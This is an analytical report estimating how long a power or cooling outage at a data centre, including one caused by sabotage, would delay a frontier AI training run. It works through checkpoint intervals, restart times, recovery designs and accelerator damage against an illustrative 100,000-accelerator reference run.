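# How far facility sabotage sets back a frontier training run

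## What has to be estimated, and the case used throughout

Facility sabotage is deliberate damage to the buildings and equipment that keep a site working. At a data centre that trains AI models, it matters mainly because it can cut off electricity or cooling, and the computers need both to run. Developers train each frontier model, the most capable kind, in a continuous computation that lasts weeks or months, so an interruption delays the finished model. The delay can be estimated without knowing how the attack happened, because the estimate starts when power or cooling fails. The calculation would be much the same if a storm or an equipment fault had caused the failure.

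In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another drone damaged one in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of how states compete over AI, takes the strikes as a sign that data centres have become strategic targets. Whether hitting one would change any state's position in that competition depends first on how long it would delay a training run.

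### Why one fault can stop every accelerator

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats many times with new text. Recent frontier training takes around 10^26 elementary calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that would take about 400 million years. Developers therefore use accelerators by the hundred thousand. These are chips, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do this arithmetic very fast.

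Here, "the training run" means the final one, which produces the model that gets a name. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that it follows a long series of experiments, trial models and abandoned ideas. An incident that disrupts the experiments also harms the developer, but the experiments have no planned finishing date to measure a delay against.

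No single accelerator could hold a frontier model, or get through the text in time, so developers divide up both. A group of accelerators holds one copy of the model between them, each with its own slice. Many such groups work on different text at the same time. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Each group works out how its own batch of text would change the parameters.
2. The groups exchange these proposed changes over the network and take the average.
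3. Every group applies the same average, so that all the copies stay identical.

The next step can't begin until every group has contributed to the average. A group with a dead accelerator is missing part of its copy of the model and can't contribute, so all the other groups have to wait. For small faults, engineers can swap in a spare, or drop the failed group and carry on with the rest. When a whole building goes offline, the run generally stops and they have to set it up again.

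The current state of the run is held in the accelerators' memory, which is erased when the power fails. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume: the parameters, the running averages that govern how far each parameter moves at a step, and the place reached in the training text. After an interruption, training resumes from a recent checkpoint instead of starting again. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Blackwell Achieves Record Training Scale With 8,192 GPUs* describes NVIDIA's recovery software as working this way. The training done since that checkpoint must be repeated, and this repeated work is the rollback loss. Saving more often reduces the rollback loss but increases the time spent saving.

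A durable checkpoint is saved on storage that survives a loss of power at the site. An off-site checkpoint is a durable checkpoint kept at another location, so it survives even if the site is destroyed.

### Power, cooling and the size of current sites

Electricity comes from the public grid, a power plant built for the data centre, or both, usually with diesel generators as backup. A substation lowers the voltage, and distribution equipment inside the buildings feeds the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the chips. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one current NVIDIA rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data centre.

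Almost all of that power turns into heat. In most new AI sites, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a separate loop of water. Chillers or cooling towers then release it outdoors. Some sites use outside air instead. If cooling fails, the chips slow down and then switch off to avoid damage, so training stops even though the electricity still flows.

A site's power can be measured in two ways. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware, while total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* converts IT power to total facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The group estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures are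 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The newest estimates, from late 2026, put three sites at or above 800 MW of IT power. Epoch AI gives 1,246 MW for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, 1,037 MW for the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Colossus 2 also has the most computing capacity, at 1,475,000 "H100-equivalents", but Abilene is second with 1,019,000 and New Carlisle third with 818,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a GPU from 2022, so a site's number of H100-equivalents can be higher or lower than its number of chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as 300,000 H100-equivalents. The newer NVIDIA chips at Colossus 2 each count for more than one H100-equivalent. Company filings listed at least 440,000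 of them by June 2026, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts into 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

Figures for New Carlisle also go out of date quickly. Clancy and Naugle's paper of June 2026 lists the site at 471,566 H100-equivalents, which is easily misquoted as "471,000 processors", and 751 MW. Both figures come from Epoch AI's database and match its estimate for December 2025. The IT power at that date was 626 MW, so the 751 MW is almost certainly total facility power (626 × 1.2). Clancy and Naugle treat it as the power of the hardware alone and add 14% for overhead, which probably counts the overhead twice. Measured by IT power, the site goes from 626 MW in December 2025 to 1,037 MW in October 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

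None of this gives the size of a training run. A site can serve several users and many jobs at once, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns, and capacity is not the same as actual draw. The largest run with a public figure is a good deal smaller than the largest site. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, in an interview that PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes. (The same article speaks of 100,000 server *racks*, which would mean over seven million GPUs and must be a slip.)

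### Outage, lost compute, setback and lead

A report that an AI site "lost ten hours" could mean several things. One is the outage, the period in which the site cannot supply power or cooling for training. The term covers only the plant, so the chips may or may not still work when the outage ends.

Lost compute is measured in accelerator-hours, each being one accelerator for one hour. It is the figure to use for the cost of the incident, since it includes the time healthy accelerators spent idle or repeating work. The setback is how many days later than planned the finished model arrives. The lead is how long one developer or country is ahead of another in model capability. An incident may shorten the lead by the full setback, by part of it, or not at all.

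Suppose a run uses 100,000 accelerators, half in each of two buildings, and one building loses power for six hours. Training stops on all 100,000. The last checkpoint is an hour old, so an hour of training has to be repeated, and after the power returns the engineers need five hours to get training back to normal speed. The six-hour outage therefore sets the run back twelve hours. Unless the developer finds other work for the building that still has power, the loss is 1.2 million accelerator-hours, four times the result of multiplying the 50,000 accelerators without power by six hours. Now suppose the developer had planned four weeks of testing between the end of training and release, and makes up the half-day during testing. The model is released on the planned date, and the developer keeps its lead over a rival three months behind.

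The delay to the model can also exceed the length of the outage. If a brief loss of cooling breaks thousands of accelerators, the outage may end within an hour but still delay the model by days.

### The setback sum

For a run that waits for its own site to come back, four stretches of time add up:

**setback = rollback loss + outage + restart time + time lost to slower running afterwards**

Restart time means the time from the return of power and cooling until training advances again at normal speed, or at the best speed that the surviving hardware allows. The first three terms are durations, while the fourth has to be calculated from *f*, the speed after the restart as a fraction of normal speed. If repairs restore full speed after *d* days, the run loses *d* × (1 − *f*) days. For example, it loses one day over ten days at 90% speed. If the repairs never come and the remaining training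 would take *r* days at normal speed, it takes *r*/*f* days instead, a loss of *r* × (1/*f* − 1) days. With *r* = 30 and 90% speed, the loss is about 3.3 days.

Training speed falls roughly in proportion to the loss of working accelerators, or slightly more, because one broken chip can put its whole group out of use. It need not fall while spares can replace the broken ones. Attrition is the share of accelerators that no longer work after an incident. The fourth term depends on how far attrition exceeds the stock of spares and how long replacements take to arrive.

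The planned length of the run affects the sum only if the run has to finish at reduced speed, when the number of days remaining matters. The number of accelerators is not in the sum. A run four times as large loses four times as many accelerator-hours in the same outage, but the model is late by the same number of days, unless the larger machine takes longer to restart or repair.

The sum also assumes that waiting is the best option. A developer with a second site might move the run there, and the sum would then include the transfer time instead of the outage.

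Which term is largest depends on the kind of incident, and incidents fall into three grades. In the mildest, a stop without damage, the facility loses power or cooling and later regains it, and all the equipment still works. The fourth term is then zero, and the setback is the outage plus some hours. In the middle grade, some equipment is damaged, whether accelerators or the plant that powers and cools them. Damaged plant lengthens the outage and damaged accelerators slow the run afterwards, so the estimate depends on attrition, spares and the lead time of replacements (the wait between order and delivery).

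The most serious case is long-term loss of the site. The outage lasts longer than it makes sense to wait, so the sum is no longer useful as it stands. The setback then depends on whether an off-site checkpoint exists and whether another site has room for the run. If no checkpoint survives, the rollback loss, normally hours, becomes the entire run up to that day.

### The reference case

To keep the estimates comparable, all of them start from one illustrative run. It describes no actual developer or site.

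| Quantity | Reference case |
|---|---|
| Accelerators in the run | 100,000 |
| Planned length | 90 days |
| Planned compute | 216 million accelerator-hours |
| Time of the incident | end of day 60 |
| Compute done before it | 144 million accelerator-hours |
| Compute still to do | 72 million accelerator-hours |
| Durable checkpoints | every two hours |
| Spares | 2,000 accelerators (2%), on top of the 100,000 |

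The number of accelerators in the reference run is based on the GPT-6 Astra run. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first two buildings at Abilene together hold about 100,000 GPUs and have 206 MW of IT power. The site has eight such buildings, so the reference run would fill a quarter of it.

Ninety days is a conservative length, since a frontier run that began today might well be planned for longer. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, gives 90 days as the upper end for large runs of the Llama 3 generation, Meta's models of 2024. Among 13 notable models of 2025 with a known training time, Clancy and Naugle find a median of 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, and a maximum of 135 days. According to Epoch AI, runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argues that beyond roughly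 nine months, a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. For most incidents, a longer run would change the setback very little, for the reason given above.

The checkpoint interval and the stock of spares have weaker support. Both are assumed, plausible round numbers, and a developer who knows the real values should use those instead. With a durable checkpoint every two hours, the run can lose at most 200,000 accelerator-hours of finished work, about 0.1% of the total. Each day at a standstill loses 2.4 million accelerator-hours, twelve times as much. If the site burned down and no checkpoint existed anywhere else, the developer would have to repeat all 144 million accelerator-hours of finished work.

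## Counting the work lost and the time to restart

If the power fails and nothing breaks, the setback consists of the rollback loss, the outage and the restart time. The length of the outage depends on the plant, and the other two depend on how the developer runs its training. Several developers have published figures for rollback loss and restart time, because large runs often stop and restart for ordinary reasons.

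### How often a developer should save

Training usually pauses for a moment during a save, while the accelerators copy out their contents, and the developer has to weigh these pauses against the rollback loss. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found the best compromise in 1974, long before anyone trained language models, and Daly later refined it. The Young/Daly rule uses three quantities:

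- *C* is the time for which one save pauses training.
- *M* is the mean time between failures.
- *T* is the interval between saves, which the developer chooses.

With one save per interval, saving takes up the fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys the work of half an interval. One failure occurs in every stretch of length *M*, so repeating this work takes up the fraction *T*/(2*M*). Together:

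**share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)**

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), equals zero, which gives

**T = √(2 × C × M)**

At this interval the two terms are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out, so the developer spends as much time saving as repeating lost work. The best interval grows with the square root of the pause, so a pause four times as long only doubles the interval.

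The rule omits the restart time because a failure requires the same restart however often the developer saves, but this is an approximation. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives Daly's version, which adds the downtime and the recovery time to *M*. This lengthens the best interval by just over 1% with a failure every three hours and a five-minute recovery, and by about 25% with a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery.

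Many estimates of *M* for AI training trace back to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of Meta's 2024 run to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Frontier runs now use several times as many chips, but few developers have published anything as detailed. Training stopped 466 times during the 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or for changes to the settings and data, and the other 419 were unexpected. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

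In the paper's list of causes, faults in the GPUs and their memory account for 268 of the 419. (That is 64%. The paper gives 58.7%, but one row of the list has the wrong percentage.) Network switches and cables caused 35, and the power supplies of individual servers caused three. The list has no entry for a loss of power or cooling to the whole site, so it covers only ordinary failures.

Over 54 days (1,296 hours), the run failed about every three hours, or once per 50,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies the rule to this failure rate. It estimates from the speed of Meta's storage that one save paused training for about 2.5 seconds. With *M* at about 11,000 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 2.5 × 11,000), or roughly 235 seconds, which Epoch AI gives as about four minutes. At that interval, saving and repeated work each take up about 1% of the time.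 Recovery adds nearly 3%, using Epoch AI's rough figure of five minutes once every three hours. The total is compatible with Meta's report that useful training took up more than 90% of the time.

The best interval between saves for Meta would have been four minutes, but the one it actually used may have been much longer. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar optimum for the same run, a save every 32 training steps, or two to four minutes. But it also notes that earlier work at Meta used an interval of 30 minutes. At that interval, each failure would destroy a quarter of an hour's work on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives 30 minutes as typical, and explains it partly by the side effects of saving. In its measurements, a save running in the background made each training step seven times as long.

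Saves are better documented for a smaller run, described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters. The run trained a model of 102 billion parameters in late 2025 on 480 GPUs of a 504-GPU cluster, with the rest kept as spares. Lablup estimates from the storage traffic that each save paused training for 18 to 31.7 seconds, depending on the phase. The run failed every 56.2 hours on average. The rule gives a best save interval of 45 minutes for the longest phase and one hour for a later phase, but the actual intervals were 2.2 and 3.3 hours respectively. The mean loss over 23 failures was 0.98 hours, a little under half of the usual interval.

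This developer lost little extra time by saving at a third of the best frequency. In the longest phase it lost 2.2% of its time, and the best interval would have reduced that to 1.3%. Because a developer can miss the optimum by this much and hardly notice, the rule is a poor guide to how often any particular developer saves. An estimate of the setback should use the actual interval if it is known.

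The 23 losses also varied. When operators ended a session themselves, they tended to do it just after a save and lost three to six minutes of work. Unexpected failures late in an interval lost two to three hours. Operators can't choose when a sudden power loss happens, so the work lost can range from none to a full interval.

### Copies in memory and copies on storage

At the Llama 3 failure rate, a run on 100,000 accelerators would fail every 30 minutes. The reference run saves a durable checkpoint only every two hours. Epoch AI gives the expected time to complete an interval *T* as *M* × (e^(*T*/*M*) − 1), plus the time to save, where *M* is the mean time between failures. If the run went back to a durable checkpoint after each failure, two hours of progress would take about 27 hours. It therefore needs a quicker kind of checkpoint for ordinary failures.

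Developers can keep this quicker checkpoint in memory. Each server sends a copy of its part of the training state to other servers, which hold it in their accelerators' memory or in host memory, the ordinary memory used by a computer's main processor. If a server fails, its replacement fetches the copy from one of those servers. Epoch AI estimates that sending copies to four other GPUs would take about 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a save to storage, and notes that Google DeepMind described a similar method for its Gemini models. Zhao and colleagues' system makes such a copy at every training step, using otherwise idle network capacity. It cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29 on a cluster of 128 GPUs.

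These copies protect a run very well against ordinary failures. A run loses its state only if every server holding a copy of the same part fails within the same few seconds. In Epoch AI's model, going from two copies to three makes that about four million times rarer. But the model assumes that servers fail independently, and when a whole site loses power, every copy is lost at once, however many there are. Epoch AI therefore leaves power outages and fires out of its model, and says that protecting against them requires checkpoints on remote storage.

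After a site-wide stop, the run goes back to its last durable checkpoint. In the reference case, the mean loss is one hour, which is 100,000 accelerator-hours or about 0.05% of the run.

Two hours is close to the interval in Lablup's run but probably too long for a run of 100,000 accelerators. Meta's method for that scale, described below, saves to durable storage every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or every 33 minutes, which would cut the mean loss to 17 minutes. But a developer that uses copies in memory to recover from ordinary failures has little reason to save to durable storage that often. For the durable checkpoints, *M* becomes the time between full restarts. If a save pauses training for 30 seconds and a full restart happens every ten days, the Young/Daly rule gives an interval of exactly two hours.

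The mean loss of one hour assumes that a save is usable as soon as it begins. On large systems, the run pauses for only seconds at the start of a save, but the save continues in the background for several minutes, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). If the power fails during those minutes, the new file is incomplete and the run restarts from the previous one. The mean loss is therefore half the interval between saves plus the writing time. If writing takes ten minutes, the mean loss is 70 minutes instead of 60.

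The other simplification is that the failure comes without warning. With a warning, the developer could save at the last moment and lose almost nothing. This method is called just-in-time checkpointing, and Aljbab and Barrak (2026) note in *FAILBENCH* that it offers no protection against an unannounced crash. In their test on a cluster of eight GPUs, the emergency save took about 0.9 seconds. A save on a frontier run would take longer, perhaps tens of seconds. Batteries might power the servers and storage for that long after an outage, and a cooling failure might leave a few minutes before the chips overheat. Neither is certain, so the reference case assumes no last-moment save.

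### Recovery when part of the run survives

Meta has taken the idea of surviving copies further than most. According to the page for its @Scale engineering conferences, it used 100,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 and found that larger runs failed more often and took longer to start. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, February 2026) reports that with the usual synchronous recovery, every GPU has to reconnect and load the last checkpoint after each failure, which takes up to ten minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and recovery takes the full ten, only eight minutes go to training, so the effective training time is 44%.

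Their alternative divides the GPUs into replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its own replica stops, and the others leave it out of the average and carry on. The stopped replica is difficult to bring back because the model has changed in the meantime. It fetches the latest state from a healthy replica while the others compute the next step. It then contributes zeros to the average for that step, receives the same result as the others, and applies it. After the step, all the copies are identical again, and the other replicas have barely had to wait.

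Salpekar and colleagues tested this on about 98,000 H100s, in 12 replicas spread over four buildings, by shutting down one replica and letting it rejoin. They calculate that effective training time would rise to 80%. In each 18-minute period, all 12 replicas would train for eight minutes, training would stop for three, and 11 replicas would train for seven, which gives (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18.

Both percentages are calculated from estimated failure rates and a few large tests, and the 80% looks somewhat optimistic. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica came back. Counting both pauses gives about 72%. The three-minute figure depends on two fixes that Meta had made or designed but had not yet tried at full scale. The 44% is also sensitive to the failure rate. On about 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions a day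 per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 50 minutes, and the old method would already reach 80%. Either the larger cluster failed more often per server or the 18-minute estimate is cautious.

The dispute hardly matters for a site-wide stop. A replica can rejoin the run only if another replica is still running and holds the current state. If all four buildings lose power, no running replica is left to copy from, and the run has to restart from durable storage. Salpekar and colleagues keep durable checkpoints for this kind of full-system reboot.

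The design does help if only part of the site goes down. In the earlier example, one of two buildings lost power for six hours, the restart took five more, and the run lost twelve hours in total. If each building had held complete replicas, the other could have continued the run at half speed. The run would have lost about five and a half hours and no finished work. It is less certain whether losing a building's replicas for that long would harm the model. In tests with 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at once, for as long as 4,000 steps, and found no distinguishable effect on the finished model. They acknowledge that results at that size may not carry over to a full-sized run.

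### A cold restart, step by step

Meta's ten-minute figure applies to servers that already have power. After a site-wide stop, several slower steps come first, and published measurements cover only the last few steps.

**Plant and cooling.** Operators check that the supply is steady and start the pumps and chillers before the chips produce any heat. They also have reason to restore the load in stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that GPUs starting or stopping together during Llama 3 training could instantly change the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts, and the reference run is six times as large. The time these steps take counts as part of the outage, because the site cannot yet supply training. An estimate based only on when grid power returned therefore needs an extra allowance, assumed here to be one to four hours.

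**Servers.** The storage system and the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, must be available before training can begin. The reference run has about 12,500 servers if each holds eight accelerators. We assume that the servers take half an hour to an hour to start and that most of them start without help.

**Health checks.** Software tests the accelerators, memory and connections, and engineers set aside whatever fails. In an ordinary failure they have to find one faulty server, but after a power loss any server could be faulty. If 1% of them have a problem, that is 125 servers, any of which can stop a synchronous run. The assumed time is one to four hours, which covers finding the faults and switching to spares. Accelerators that never recover are counted under attrition.

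**Network.** Engineers confirm that the switches and cables between the servers work at full speed. This adds half an hour to two hours, which is also an assumption.

**Communication groups.** Measurements are available from this step on. The scheduler first allocates machines to the job, which took up to five minutes in Salpekar and colleagues' tests. Each accelerator then connects to the others it will exchange results with. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so the time grew twelvefold while the cluster grew sixfold. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects that a full restart on 600,000 GPUs could take more than an hour. At that size, restart time would no longer be independent of the number of accelerators.

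Loading the checkpoint and training data from storage took an average of 33 minutes over 20 restarts in Lablup's cluster. The servers used only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed, and requests spent much of the time waiting in queues, so a faster network would have helped little. Epoch AI's five-minute figure for Llama 3 is calculated from bandwidth and omits such delays. Salpekar and colleagues found that loading did not take much longer on larger clusters, which gives some support for assuming that it would also take about half an hour on a cluster 200 times the size of Lablup's.

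After a restart, the first training step can take several minutes instead of 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and fetch the first batches of data.

These times assume that the first attempt works, but at Lablup it often failed. Of 104 sessions that operators started by hand, only 13 reached training. Four of twelve series of automatic retries succeeded, which is a somewhat better rate, but each series contained several attempts, so the comparison overstates the advantage of automatic retries. The median time from one working session to the next was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries succeeded and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where people restarted the run. The longest was 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the long cases to failures at night or at weekends. After a site-wide stop, staff would presumably come in at once, but they would also have far more to fix.

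| Step | Time in the reference case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and cooling | counted in the outage | assumption |
| Servers, storage and scheduler | 0.5–1 hour | assumption |
| Health checks | 1–4 hours | assumption |
| Network | 0.5–2 hours | assumption |
| Allocation and communication groups | about 8 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues, 98,000 GPUs |
| Loading | about 30 minutes | Lablup, 480 GPUs |
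| First step | a few minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Failed attempts | 0–4 hours | assumption, based loosely on Lablup |

The total is between three and twelve hours, and the reference case uses six. Less than an hour of that is based on measurements. Some of the steps could overlap, which would shorten the total. A developer that has practised a cold start might well take less than three hours.

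In the reference case, a stop without damage sets the run back by the length of the outage plus seven hours, one for work lost in the rollback and six for the restart. A six-hour outage therefore delays the model by 13 hours and loses 1.3 million accelerator-hours. Saving checkpoints more often could cut the delay by at most one hour, while a well-rehearsed restart could cut it by three or more.

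### Reinforcement learning

The figures so far describe pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Some accelerators generate attempts, and others use the scores to update the parameters.

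The accelerators that update the parameters depend on one another, as in pre-training, so one failure among them can stop the updates. Each accelerator that generates attempts needs a recent copy of the parameters but can work without its neighbours, so if some of these fail, the run gets fewer attempts to learn from. A partial outage that would stop a pre-training run may therefore only slow such a run. How much it slows depends on which accelerators lost power.

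The closest experimental evidence is small-scale and concerns other kinds of training. Aljbab and Barrak compared seven ways of organising training on eight GPUs and shut down one worker in each. Most stopped completely, but two loosely coupled designs kept going. In one, workers send updates without waiting for the rest. In the other, workers average their parameters only with their neighbours. This second design processed 17.9% more examples per second after losing a worker, but the model learned no faster. Throughput can also overstate progress in reinforcement learning. If the accelerators that update the parameters are down, the others can keep producing attempts, but these come from an ageing version of the model and may be worth little.

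In reinforcement learning, a site-wide stop halts everything unless some of the attempts come from another site. Attempts in progress are also lost, which adds to the rollback loss. This matters little if an attempt takes minutes, but a long programming task may have been running for hours. The restart may be easier, because the accelerators that generate attempts can join one by one instead of all having to connect first. The reference case does not adjust for either effect. For a partial outage, its figures are best read as an upper limit for reinforcement learning.

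### How the estimate can be wrong

The mean rollback loss is one hour only if the last durable checkpoint is readable and sound. A checkpoint file can be unreadable because the power failed while the storage system was writing it, or because one of its many pieces is missing. In the reference case, the run loses another two hours of work for each additional checkpoint it has to go back, which is bearable.

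Corruption is worse because a save can preserve a model that was already damaged. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a ByteDance cluster of 9,600 GPUs had 38,236 explicit failures in three months, as well as 5,948 implicit ones, which produce no clear error message. ByteDance's software looked for sudden jumps in the training error, which appeared only after the fault had started corrupting the run. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the damage affected 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion.

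If such a fault went unnoticed for three days before the power failed, the reference run would have to go back three days and lose 7.2 million accelerator-hours of work. This is possible only if the developer has kept checkpoints that old. Lablup's partners apparently did, since each save took up about 1.3 terabytes and their stored data grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly from checkpoints.

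A restore that nobody has tried at full scale is another risk. When the Lablup cluster first started training on 60 servers, reading from storage took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Tests on two to four servers had shown no problem because the fault appeared only when all 60 sent requests at once. Engineers from several companies had to compare records to find the cause, and then cut the read time to under eight minutes. A cold start after a power failure puts the same kind of load on storage.

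Good protection against ordinary failures may increase this risk. The Llama 3 run stopped more than eight times a day, so Meta's engineers had a lot of practice restarting it. A run that recovers from surviving replicas rarely needs its durable checkpoints, so its engineers get less practice restoring from them. Epoch AI notes that cluster updates require saves to storage, so routine maintenance still provides some practice, but it does not involve starting all the servers from cold.

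Some faults appear only when training is about to resume or has already resumed. Nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement at Lablup's cluster, so the new machines could not join the job and automatic retries failed for hours. In another case, a session trained normally for 25 hours, and then 30 retries in a row failed. Slow servers hold back all the others and are harder to notice because they produce no errors. Lablup's operators found them only by comparing the speed of different sessions.

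A fault of this last kind could add more delay than everything else in the estimate. If the reference run resumed on time but at 95% of its normal speed, and nobody found the cause in the remaining 30 days of training, the slowdown would delay the model by more than another day and a half.

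## Estimating how many accelerators are damaged

The estimated setback for a stop without damage, the length of the outage plus seven hours, holds only if spares can replace every accelerator that fails. The reference run has 2,000 spares, enough to cover failures of up to 2% of its accelerators.

No operator seems to have published how many accelerators a large training site lost after a power or cooling failure, so the estimate has to rest on indirect evidence: the chips' built-in protection, overheating at other data centres, and the rate at which accelerators fail in ordinary use.

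### Throttling and automatic shutdown

A loss of power alone usually does little damage to accelerators, because a chip without power produces no heat. A loss of cooling is riskier, because the chips keep producing heat while they run. Two safeguards limit the damage. Above a set temperature, the chip throttles, lowering its clock frequency so that it works more slowly and produces less heat. If the temperature keeps rising and reaches a second, higher limit, the chip or the whole server switches off.

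Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, tested the first safeguard in 2017 on liquid-cooled servers with ordinary processors instead of GPUs. After they interrupted the cooling, processors began to throttle within 23 seconds at full load and within 56 seconds at a quarter of full load. Chips leak more current when hot, so power draw at full load first rose by about 6%. The temperature levelled off once throttling began. The researchers restored the cooling before anything could break, so the experiment doesn't show how long a chip would survive at that temperature.

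The second safeguard has worked in several recent incidents. When an Amazon data centre in Virginia overheated in May 2026, the servers switched themselves off, according to the company's status messages in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* describes the same response at a Microsoft site in western Europe in November 2025. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that in London in July 2022, Google's engineers powered down part of the company's cloud themselves to prevent damage.

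Automatic shutdown does not protect everything. A chip's sensor measures only that chip, while drives, power supplies and network equipment have their own temperature limits and often rely on room air for cooling. The room also takes time to cool. During an outage in Texas, Microsoft found that parts of its data centre heated up too fast for some hardware to shut down in time (Data Center Dynamics, 2018).

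### Why dense racks leave less time

The time between a loss of cooling and a shutdown depends on how much heat the hardware produces and how much material can absorb it. In a conventional air-cooled hall, the racks stand far apart in a large room, and the air, metal and chilled water all absorb heat. *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), a set of slides from Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, puts the tolerable length of a cooling failure at "minutes rather than seconds".

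*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that liquid cooling lets AI racks use far more power in the same space. The liquid carries heat away very well while it moves, but each rack holds only a small amount of it. Uptime Institute cautions that, with these systems, operators may have less time to ride through a fault and one cooling failure can affect several servers at once.

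The margin may shrink again with the next generation. NVIDIA's rack systems for 2026 use twice the power and can run on coolant as warm as 45 °C, according to Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026). Warmer coolant starts closer to the throttling limit, but in the 2017 experiment, fully loaded processors throttled only 11 seconds sooner with coolant at 45 °C than at 20 °C.

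A dense rack with working protection can stop safely even when nobody has time to repair the cooling first, because an automatic shutdown takes seconds and needs no staff. Having less time to respond therefore doesn't have to mean more broken chips, but operators do lose the chance to keep training through a short fault. Independent cooling loops, spare pumps and monitoring that switches over automatically can restore some of that chance. An engineer recommends all three in a Data Center Dynamics article on liquid cooling.

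### What broke when data centres overheated

Public accounts of overheating list the kinds of equipment that broke but rarely give the number of units. In the Texas case, Microsoft reported damage to "a significant number of storage servers" and to a few network devices and power units. Heat damaged storage again at one of its Australian sites in 2023. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that staff there removed and reinstalled components one by one to find which ones kept a server from starting, and had to replace several.

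Amazon's May 2026 outage comes closest to showing how much fails to recover. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* confirms that the site overheated after a cooling failure. Cooling returned to its earlier level after about 21 hours, and most of the affected virtual machines and disks then recovered. "A small number" were still impaired when Amazon closed the incident, about 28 hours after it began. Some of these may have had corrupted data rather than broken hardware, and Amazon gave no total for comparison.

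These were general cloud sites, and the accounts do not mention accelerators. The affected halls may have held few GPUs, so these cases are not evidence that GPUs survive heat better than drives do. Heat damaged storage servers in both Microsoft cases, and durable checkpoints are kept on storage servers. A training run could therefore keep every accelerator and still lose its latest checkpoint, which would increase the rollback loss rather than the attrition. An off-site checkpoint limits that loss.

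Some servers return to service and then fail again within days. *Reading between the lines of failure logs* (El-Sayed and Schroeder, 2013) analysed nine years of records from computing clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In seven of the clusters, a server had a 2% chance of failing in a random week, but a 30% to 50% chance in the week after a network failure or an environmental failure, such as a power outage.

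The increase is large, but it gives little support for high attrition. A failure in these records is any event that took the server down, and most such events leave the hardware usable. One environmental failure also made another far more likely, so part of the increase must be the same problem recurring. El-Sayed and Schroeder suspect that a few bad servers explain some of the correlations. The machines were old clusters without GPUs. The result is a reason to expect extra interruptions in the reference run during the first week after a restart.

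### How often accelerators die in ordinary use

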